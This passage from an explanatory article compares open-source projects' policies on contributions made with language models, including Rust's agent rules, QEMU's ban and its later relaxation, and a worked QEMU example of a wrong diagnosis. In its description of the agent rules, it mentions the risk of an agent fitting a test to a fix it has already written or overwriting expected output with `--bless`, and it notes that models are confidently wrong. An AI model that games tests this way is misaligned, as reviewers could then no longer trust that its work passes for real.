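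The ban covers style as well as accuracy, so it excludes some good reports. A person who has reproduced a bug ten times still can't post a model's correct description of it as their own comment. People who don't write English can post in their native language and can add a machine translation if they disclose it. The policy discourages posting only the translation, because readers then can't check it against the original.

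### What the guidance adds for code

The project accepts code written by a model only as an experiment, except for trivial changes. A reviewer has to agree in advance to look at it, the change must be extremely unlikely to endanger Rust's memory safety, and both author and reviewer have to understand it fully. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period come from models, the project stops merging new ones until the share falls below half, for at least ten days.

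The accompanying guide, the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, asks contributors to check their understanding against the existing code, documentation and tests. It also tells them not to "rely on the LLM as a source of truth". Contributors can get better advice by having the model read those materials first, but they still have to check it.

Anyone fixing a bug has to see the test fail before the change and pass after it. The project will not merge untested code from a model, even if the tests are hard to write.

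Contributors also have to read any changes to the expected output of existing tests. Many of Rust's tests compare the compiler's messages with a saved copy, and the option `--bless` replaces that copy with whatever the compiler prints now. If a fix makes a message wrong, `--bless` saves the wrong message as the expected one and the test passes.

Before opening the pull request, contributors should try to explain the change to themselves. The guide suggests questions for this:

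- What is the bug, when does it happen, how severe is it and what causes it?
- Why is this the right fix, and what are the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives?
- Which edge cases exist, and does the code handle them?
- What did the surrounding code rely on, and is that still true?
- What behaviour stays the same, and which test establishes that?
- Why does the test trigger the bug?
- What is still uncertain?

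The question of why the test triggers the bug is particularly useful because it can expose a test that fits the wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example, where the agent blamed empty file names, a contributor would struggle to explain how an empty name reproduces a crash that users saw with large files.

The last question lets contributors admit doubt. The project's members would rather help someone who is unsure than trace the source of a wrong guess later. A model can answer all seven questions too, and the guide accepts its answers as a starting point, but contributors must be able to explain the change themselves. The guide also recommends having a different model look for flaws in the change, which is useful mainly where the two models make different mistakes.

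### A useful disclosure and a useless one

In the guide's best example of a disclosure, a contributor reports how a model diagnosed why a website's files were not being served from a cache, a store of ready-made copies. The model compared response headers from two delivery services and traced the problem to an unconditional `return(pass)`, an instruction to bypass the cache. It then checked the project's history for the reason somebody had added the instruction, and changed the configuration.

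A reviewer can tell from this that the diagnosis, the explanation of the old code, and the fix all came from the model. The reviewer also knows what evidence the model used and can look at the same headers and commits.

The guide's bad example contains only the words "Generated with Claude Code" and a line naming Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. It could mean that a model had the idea and wrote everything, or that the contributor diagnosed the bug and had the model write the fix. Rust's reviewers care whether the model came up with the idea or only carried it out, not which model it was. The kernel developer who suggested replacing model names with "LLM [triage, tests]" had a similar concern.

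Contributors have to write the disclosure themselves. They may ask a model to review it privately, but a model may not draft it.

### The gates for an agent

The repository's AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for instructions, turns these rules into a fixed order of steps. Nelson's policy requires every rule to also appear in documentation for humans, so that people who never use a model can find it. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* may, however, set stricter limits for agents.

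Suppose rustdoc lists the same function twice in a page's sidebar, and a contributor asks an agent to fix it. The agent first checks that rustdoc's code belongs to this repository. If the bug were in Cargo, Rust's package manager, the agent would have to send the contributor to Cargo's repository without investigating. For the rustdoc bug, it then checks whether the fix needs text that only a human may write, such as a new warning message. It also asks who has agreed to review the change and may not edit anything until the contributor names a reviewer.

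Next, the agent adds a test that checks that the function appears once in the sidebar. It runs the test and waits for the command to finish. It must see the expected failure before it edits rustdoc, and it may not write the test and the fix in the same step. A run with `--bless` does not count, because it overwrites the expected output.

This order is stricter than the rule for people, who may write the fix first and then run the test on the old code. It prevents an agent from adjusting the test to suit a fix it has already written.

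If no existing test can check the sidebar without changes to rustdoc's own code, the agent has to stop and ask, because the project does not want it to decide alone how to test that part of the program.

After the failing test, the agent has to classify the code it wants to change as sensitive for soundness or not. Rust promises that a program written without the keyword `unsafe` cannot cause certain memory errors, and a soundness bug breaks that promise. It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* describes the restriction simply as keeping out bugs that break Rust's safety guarantees. Here is a program fragment that the compiler should reject:

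`let s = String::from("hi"); let r = &s; drop(s); println!("{r}");`

It creates a piece of text `s`, makes `r` refer to it, frees the text and then tries to print it through `r`. If a compiler bug let this program through, it would read memory it had already freed. Every correct program might still compile and run as before, so ordinary tests could all pass. Catching the bug requires testing a program that should *not* compile.

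The sidebar bug has nothing to do with soundness, so the agent can write the fix and rerun the test. If the contributor had asked it to fix a crash in the compiler's type checker, the agent would have had to add a failing test, report the result and stop, however small the fix looked. Such a crash may be harmless, because the compiler stops without producing a program, but a careless fix could make the compiler continue with the wrong type and produce a dangerous program. The agent must also stop if it is unsure how to classify the code. The failing test is still useful to the people who will write the fix.

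The policy strongly discourages members of the Rust organisation from submitting such code in pull requests, but lets them decide for themselves. Reviewers must close pull requests that contain such code from anyone else. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* suggests keeping models away from parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong".

Before pushing the sidebar fix to a public repository, the agent asks the contributor to confirm that they understand the change, have tested it, and have personally reviewed the full diff since the last edit. The agent's own review doesn't count, and it has to wait until the contributor confirms all three, though it can't tell whether they are lying.

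### Why write rules that nobody can enforce?

Rust's policy acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It aims to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor has to choose between following a rule and deliberately breaking it. It cites rules against money laundering as background. A bank that asks where money came from won't catch every criminal, but a customer who lies can't later claim that nobody asked.

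Rust's pull request template includes a question about whether the author used a model. If the author deletes it without answering, reviewers have a reason to close the pull request. A false answer violates the Code of Conduct and brings a warning first, then possibly a ban for a repeat. Nelson calls the policy's unenforceable parts "not a bug", because moderators can identify a violation from what someone did and consider intent only when deciding how to respond.

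This explains why disclosure rules can be worth writing down, but curl's experience gives reason to doubt that people will follow them. curl also required reporters to declare any AI use, and people soon stopped admitting it because doing so brought extra questions. Rust contributors have a similar reason to hide it, since those who disclose model-written code need a reviewer who has volunteered in advance. The threat of a ban may not deter them if they expect the lie to go unnoticed.

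The policy doesn't require reviewers to look for lies, and it warns them that style is not evidence. People who write English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who explain too much are the most likely to be falsely accused. Yet the guidance for reviewers lets them close a pull request that lacks a disclosure if a model "obviously" wrote it. One listed sign is a description that names the exact tests its author ran. A contributor who has learned from other projects to report every test could write such a description without a model.

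Reviewers can check whether a contributor verified a claim more easily than whether they disclosed using a model. A reviewer who doubts a bug can ask for the steps to reproduce it and try them, no matter who or what found it. For borderline pull requests, the guidance recommends that reviewers ask the author to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words or justify the tests. The author may still get help from a model, but the bug must also occur on the reviewer's computer.

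### Wrists, veterans and newcomers

In the public discussion *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a programmer with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about speech recognition and autocompletion, which reduce typing but may now use a language model. Someone replied that simple speech recognition should be fine without disclosure, though the policy doesn't mention it.

The policy treats code from an editor's autocompletion like code from a chat. Most suggestions are trivial, but contributors have to disclose even those. The same person replied that this requirement was probably excessive and that they were open to relaxing it. A blanket exception would go too far, however. Another participant pointed out that GitHub Copilot's suggestions range from typo corrections to whole blocks of code, some of them "almost right yet subtly wrong". An exception for completing a name that the programmer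 already intended to type would help people with injured wrists without exempting those blocks.

A contributor with more than 100 merged or submitted pull requests over more than a decade objected that the policy presumes model-assisted work is inferior. They found it insulting that their request for a reviewer ended up in a chat channel called "#llm-mentoring". The person who replied was sympathetic but asked them to hold off using models to create contributions during the experiment, and added that opponents of models had also had a bad year.

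Judging each contribution on its merits would be fairer to this person, but someone would have to review each one. Requiring contributors to find a reviewer first avoids that work when nobody wants to do it. The rule is probably harder on newcomers, who may not know any reviewers. They can use the same chat channel to describe their experience, the problem they want to solve and how they expect to test a solution, but no reviewer has to volunteer. Newcomers are also not allowed to use a model to write code for issues marked as easy, which the project reserves for learning.

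The policy also warns newcomers to expect closer scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people with less ownership of the code instead received faster approval and lighter reviews than core members. More than 67.5% of the AI-assisted pull requests it examined came from people without prior ownership of the code, and 86.9% of the projects had no guidelines for using agents.

### The stricter proposal, RFC 3959

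While the teams were discussing Nelson's policy, clarfonthey (2026) proposed rules for the whole Rust organisation in *Project-wide LLM policy*. The proposal appeared on 4 May 2026 as RFC 3959 (an RFC, or request for comments, is Rust's formal type of proposal). In the first version, clarfonthey wanted contributors to disclose any use of a model that might have affected their work. The worst penalty for an honest person would be having a contribution rejected.

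On 14 May clarfonthey changed the proposal so that it would ban all non-trivial use, mainly because of news that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running on a data centre in Memphis that clarfonthey considered especially harmful. The purpose of disclosure would now be to show that a model had not influenced the result.

The two proposals differ partly because they address different questions. The rules for discussing Nelson's proposal, which DeVault (2026) quotes in a post also titled *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, excluded the environment, copyright, long-term social effects and moral judgements about users. The main argument in RFC 3959 is ethical. Having contributors verify bugs would not persuade someone who opposes data centres on ethical grounds.

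The stricter proposal is more lenient in places. It requires no disclosure for accurate speech recognition or basic autocompletion, which it treats as trivial, so it would have satisfied the programmer with injured wrists. Contributors who use a model for research are expected to explain themselves only if a maintainer is confused or wants to know how they reached a conclusion. The proposal suggests that maintainers ask "what was your thought process?" instead of "did you use an LLM?" The first question is also better for checking a diagnosis.

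A blind former contributor, ahicks92, objected that the proposal ignored what models do for disabled people. A friend of theirs with no coding knowledge had used Claude to make three accessibility add-ons for games. Other commenters, some of whom had contributed to Rust, wrote that they would contribute only if the project adopted rules at least this strict. The project could therefore lose contributors whether or not it adopts the proposal, and the comments aren't enough to tell which choice would lose more.

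According to clarfonthey's proposal page, Rust's Leadership Council took RFC 3959 off its agenda on 11 June because there was nothing concrete to decide. The council said it would accept a new nomination once the teams had dealt with Nelson's policy and there was a concrete request to consider. In the meantime, the Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026) describes a council member's idea for a committee of four or five people with differing views who could write a policy for the whole project. If the council creates the committee, its rules will override Nelson's.

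### What the experiment will measure

Nelson wants the experiment to show whether people do useful things with models, whether they learn, and whether they contribute again. The project labels the pull requests "ai-assisted" and collects them in a private channel for its members. It also plans a survey of maintainers and recent contributors. By 23 October 2026, the public discussion contained no results from the labeled pull requests or the survey.

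The channel collects pull requests, not issues, so even good results would reveal little about whether people verify bugs before reporting them. To measure this, the project would have to count the reports in which people disclosed a model's help and record how many described real bugs. curl's confirmed rate is a similar measure for vulnerabilities. Rust would also need to compare these reports with ones from before August, but nobody had to disclose anything then, so it may be difficult to tell how much the new rule has changed.

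## Projects that let a model advise but not write

QEMU had a stricter code policy than Rust did. Until December 2026, it refused all code written by a model, but contributors could still take a model's advice.

QEMU is a program that imitates a computer's hardware so that people can run an operating system made for a different kind of machine. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) gives QEMU's size as 5 to 11.5 million lines of code, depending on how one counts.

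### A ban based on licences

Under QEMU's *Code provenance*, the project declined any contribution that maintainers believed to "include or derive from AI generated content". The ban did not apply to other uses, "such as researching APIs or algorithms, static analysis, or debugging", provided the output stayed out of the contribution. (Static analysis means looking for errors in code without running it.)

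The reasons for the ban were legal. QEMU's contributors, like the Linux kernel's, sign off each patch to certify that they have the right to submit it. Models are trained on code under many licences, some incompatible with QEMU's, and the law on who owns their output was unsettled. QEMU's developers did not see how anyone could honestly certify model-generated code.

QEMU developers worked out the exemption on the project's mailing list in June 2025 (QEMU, 2025). One developer drafted a sentence on permitted uses, with no condition about output, and suggested putting it further down the page, where it would not distract from the ban. Another pointed out that documentation raised the same concerns as code. By the fifth version, QEMU's *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs*, the ban covered "content" instead of only code, and the exemption included the condition about output.

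QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini later wrote in *docs/code-provenance* that the policy was about generated content, not the tools that generate it. In another change to the same document, he explained that even an approved exception would not solve the copyright problem, and would only mean that the project was comfortable with a contributor's argument for using the tool.

So the exemption doesn't show that QEMU's developers considered models reliable at debugging. A contributor who asks a model whether a function counts in bytes or in blocks isn't copying anyone's code, even if the answer is wrong. Only the sign-off part of the policy applies to a wrong answer, and QEMU treats signing off as accepting responsibility for the entire patch.

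Other projects adopted the same text. In July 2025 a developer of libvirt, which manages virtual machines, proposed copying it and changing only the project's name and a link. Fehlig (2025) approved the patch and had already thought the policy would suit related projects.

### QEMU relaxes the ban

QEMU's developers used the exemption themselves. In February 2026, a reviewer of QEMU's *[PATCH 3/8] AGENTS.md*, a proposed instruction file for agents, noted that people could still use agents for learning and debugging. On 29 May, Bennée's *[PATCH v4 00/12] AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills* combined a new policy with instructions for agents on building QEMU, exploring its code and reviewing changes.

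The same day, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed allowing generated code where the project could easily remove it if a copyright problem emerged. The proposal covered tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Bonzini argued that models had improved and that projects accepting generated code had not run into serious legal trouble.

The proposal kept the ban's exemption for research and debugging and added rules about accuracy. Contributors would have to fact-check every technical detail in generated documentation, because models are "prone to being confidently wrong". They would also have to confirm that a generated regression test fails without the fix and "passes for the right reason".

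Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was uneasy about generated documentation because, he wrote, only human readers can catch its mistakes, while generated code at least has to compile and pass tests. He added that documentation should record what the developers intended. If a function drops the last byte of a file by mistake, a model that writes documentation from the code may describe this as normal, and the next contributor who looks it up will conclude that there is no bug. Checking a finding against the documentation, as curl's team did with Mythos's findings, works only if the documentation is independent of the code.

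Michael Tsirkin replied that models help people who don't write English natively. Maydell didn't object to a model correcting or translating what a person had written, but did not want it drafting documentation from scratch. Bonzini agreed with both points but still saw some uses, such as adding information from the tests to the documentation.

QEMU relaxed its ban in December. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project now accepts small amounts of generated code if contributors label it "AI-used-for:". The developers could not agree on large changes and postponed that decision.

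QEMU's new rules are more lenient about code, but they tighten the policy on prose by forbidding generated messages to maintainers. A human has to write every issue, description and reply, although a model may correct the grammar and people may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools.

QEMU introduced its label two months after the Linux kernel dropped a similar one, a change that Posch covered. Bonzini's version of the label states what the model was used for instead of naming the model, and "research" is one of the permitted purposes. Under that version, contributors would add the label whenever a model had "substantively" shaped a patch, even if they had typed every line themselves. OpenNET describes the label in the adopted rules as marking code that AI created, so it is less clear whether a hand-written patch needs one.

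### Diagnoses in QEMU's bug tracker

The ban has never kept model output out of QEMU's bug tracker. Bennée writes that reports have risen sharply since about March 2026 and that one account opened 120 plausible issues within minutes. Reports now usually include at least a test case and a command to run it, which developers want. Many also include a long explanation of the cause, of widely varying quality.

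One report of nearly 4,000 words was about migration, in which QEMU moves a running virtual machine to another computer. After reading for a while, Bennée worked out that the receiving program stops if someone tampers with the data on the way. The report's argument that this was serious was persuasive, but Bennée could not tell whether it was correct and thought a migration expert would have to decide.

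Bennée asks reporters to disclose any use of a model, review its text and cut speculation about the cause. This is sensible because developers can run the test case themselves, while an unchecked diagnosis may send them to the wrong part of a very large program.

Bennée also suggests that people who find bugs automatically should propose a patch, because a patch often shows the problem more clearly than a long description. If the patch turns into a huge redesign, the model may have misunderstood how QEMU works. The ban still applied when Bennée published this advice in September, so anyone who followed the advice had to write the patch by hand. Many would presumably have worked from the model's explanation.

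### Six other policies

The *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* of LibreLane, an open-source chip design tool, does not cover using models for research, testing and debugging unless a substantial amount of the output ends up in the contribution. But contributors must independently confirm any bug a model finds before they report it. The maintainers explain that models flag bugs that cannot occur in normal use, and odd-looking code that works around a quirk in another program. Security reports are exempt if a reproducer would be too much work, whereas the curl project wants a reproducer in security reports above all.

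Linebender, a group of Rust graphics projects, lets contributors debug and explore with a model without disclosing it, but requires disclosure for code that follows a model's outline or plan. It also asks people not to post generated analyses in discussions, "even if you vetted them". This keeps out some correct diagnoses, but the maintainers object to reading text that took less time to create than to read.

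NLnet Labs, which develops software for the internet's naming system, bans generated code and documentation in its *LLM Policy* (2026). A bug report may still include a model's suggested fix, because the suggestion can help the maintainers locate the fault. Anyone who finds or analyses an issue with a model's help must understand and verify the information they share, including the estimated severity if the issue is a vulnerability.

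OpenCraft, a company that works on the online-learning platform Open edX, encourages its staff to use a model to talk through bugs. Its *AI POLICY* requires them to verify descriptions, comments and replies to reviewers as well as code. If a model's output indicates that a reviewer's feedback has been addressed, they must check that it has. They may not present a model's output as their own assessment. The policy is mainly for staff, but it also covers how they should handle outside contributions.

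de Icaza describes the behaviour that OpenCraft wants to prevent. A "Promptsplainer" gets a confident explanation from a model and uses it to overrule a maintainer who has known the code for years. If the maintainer objects, the Promptsplainer relays the objection to the model, as some Rust contributors did with reviewers' questions.

The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches programming, based its policy on LLVM's. It hides or closes pasted output if the contributor made no effort to pick out the relevant parts and check whether they are true (The Carpentries, 2026). LLVM requires contributors to read and review generated text before they ask anyone else to. This rule covers bug reports and comments as well as code.

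The table includes QEMU's old ban because it is the clearest example of allowing a model's advice but refusing its code, and Bonzini's proposal because it added checks.

| Policy | Is advice covered? | What must be checked? | Must use be disclosed? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU, ban until December 2026 | Exempt if the output stays out | Nothing specific, but the author is responsible for the whole patch | Not for advice | The project declines the contribution |
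| QEMU, proposal by Bonzini | Exempt if the output stays out | Facts in generated documentation, and whether generated tests work | Yes, if a model substantively shaped the patch | No specific penalty |
| LibreLane | Out of scope unless substantial output is included | Any bug that a model found | Yes, for uses within its scope | Changes or closure, and loss of privileges for repeated deliberate breaches |
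| Linebender | Accepted | The contributor's own pull request, if it includes generated content | Not for debugging, but yes for code that follows a model's plan | No specific penalty, but reviewers become suspicious |
| NLnet Labs | Permitted, with responsibility for the result | Everything shared, including a vulnerability's severity | Yes | Closure or deletion without notice |
| OpenCraft, *AI POLICY* | Encouraged | Code, descriptions, comments and replies to reviewers | Yes, if the contribution was meaningful | Probable closure, and possibly a block for outsiders who keep opening unproductive issues |
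| The Carpentries | Yes, if used in developing the contribution | Whether pasted output is true | Yes | Hiding or closure |
| LLVM | Any tool allowed | All generated code and text | Yes, if substantial | A request for changes, then an "extractive" label, then a locked discussion |

### A hand-written patch with a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a program running inside QEMU writes 1,000 bytes to an emulated memory card, and only the first 512 arrive. The card stores data in 512-byte blocks, so the write needs two blocks. The fault is in a function that several emulated storage devices share. The function divides 1,000 by 512, rounds down to one block and drops the other 488 bytes.

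A contributor asks a model what is causing a bug. According to the model's answer, the memory card's own code is at fault for passing on incomplete blocks. The contributor closes the chat and writes a short patch that adds 24 zeros to the data before the card's code passes it on. The data now fills exactly two blocks, and all 1,000 original bytes arrive. The contributor writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and explains the supposed cause in their own words.

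The patch contains no generated text, but the diagnosis is wrong. Every other device that uses the shared function still loses data.

QEMU's old ban would have allowed this patch despite its "derive from" wording, because it exempted debugging as long as the patch didn't include the model's output. The contributor would have been responsible for the mistake but wouldn't have broken a specific rule about checking.

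LLVM's duty to review generated text doesn't apply, because the fix contains no generated text. The Carpentries' rule about pasted output doesn't apply either, although the contributor would have to acknowledge the model. LibreLane would not require the contributor to confirm the bug independently, because a person noticed the missing data. Its maintainers list untested fixes that ignore the surrounding code as a warning sign, but this fix has a test, even though it ignores the surrounding code.

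Under Linebender's rules, a contributor who used the model only to locate the fault was debugging and does not have to mention using it. If the model also suggested adding zeros, the patch follows a model's plan and the contributor has to disclose that. A single chat could easily contain both, and the diagnosis would be wrong in either case.

Bonzini's proposal would require the label "AI-used-for: research" if the model had substantively shaped the patch. The label might lead a reviewer to examine the explanation more closely, particularly if the contributor added a note that the research was a diagnosis. But a contributor could truthfully add the label without checking anything.

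The mistake most directly breaks NLnet Labs' rule. The description contains information from a model's analysis, so the contributor should have verified it, no matter who typed it. The mistake also breaks OpenCraft's rule, because the contributor has presented a model's conclusion as their own assessment and can't correctly explain why the fix is right. Under either rule, though, a maintainer would notice the breach only by questioning the diagnosis.

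Some projects may prefer a simpler rule. *Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that projects can copy, does not restrict private tools but bars reports and fixes for problems the contributor has not reproduced. That rule would have stopped a patch for an imaginary bug but not this one, because the contributor did see the data go missing, and reproducing a bug does not show what causes it.

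The missing check is to write the same 1,000 bytes to another device that uses the shared function. If the memory card's code were at fault, all 1,000 would arrive. Only 512 do, so the contributor would know to look outside that code. Finding another such device requires searching the source code, and the test itself might take a few minutes.

### Is ordinary responsibility enough?

Perhaps none of this needs a rule about models. People blamed the wrong code before language models existed, and the contributor could have got the same wrong idea from a colleague or an old forum post. The patch would have been just as bad, and the contributor would have been just as responsible for it.

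Several organisations emphasise responsibility over restrictions on tools. Debian's developers rejected a ban on AI-assisted contributions and made disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). In *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, Brooks (2026) of the software company Red Hat also puts human accountability ahead of banning particular tools. Bennée points out that earlier bug-finding tools also caused a wave of changes, and expects the current wave to pass too.

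Contributors' ordinary responsibility for their patches is also easier to enforce than a rule that applies only to models' diagnoses. A hand-written patch doesn't show whether its author consulted a model, so such a rule would depend entirely on contributors' honesty. It also wouldn't cover a contributor who guessed the cause of a bug without help.

But holding contributors responsible mainly determines who is at fault after something goes wrong. A newcomer wouldn't learn from it to test a second storage device. Contributors may be willing to check a diagnosis if a project explains how, just as many of the kernel's bug reporters were willing to write a fix.

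A model's diagnosis also changes what a reviewer can infer from a patch. Someone who found the cause of a bug by reading the code would probably have come across the shared function. Bonzini writes that a reviewer of AI-assisted work can no longer assume that the submitter "has reasoned through every line". But the reviewer may still assume this if the patch is hand-written and the contributor describes it in their own words, even when the diagnosis came from a model. Rules that require human prose can make this mistake more likely by removing the style that would have made the reviewer suspicious, although putting a diagnosis in one's own words may also expose gaps in it.

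A better rule would have contributors explain how they established the cause for every diagnosis, whatever its source. For the memory card, a good one-sentence answer that a reviewer could test would be, "The same write to another device also loses 488 bytes, so the fault is in the shared function."

Contributors who can't answer a question about their patch can still send it. LLVM and the Carpentries both want contributors to explain open questions and uncertainties. The contributor could write, "This stops the data loss on memory cards. The explanation of the cause came from a model, and I haven't tested other devices." The reviewer would then know which test to run first.
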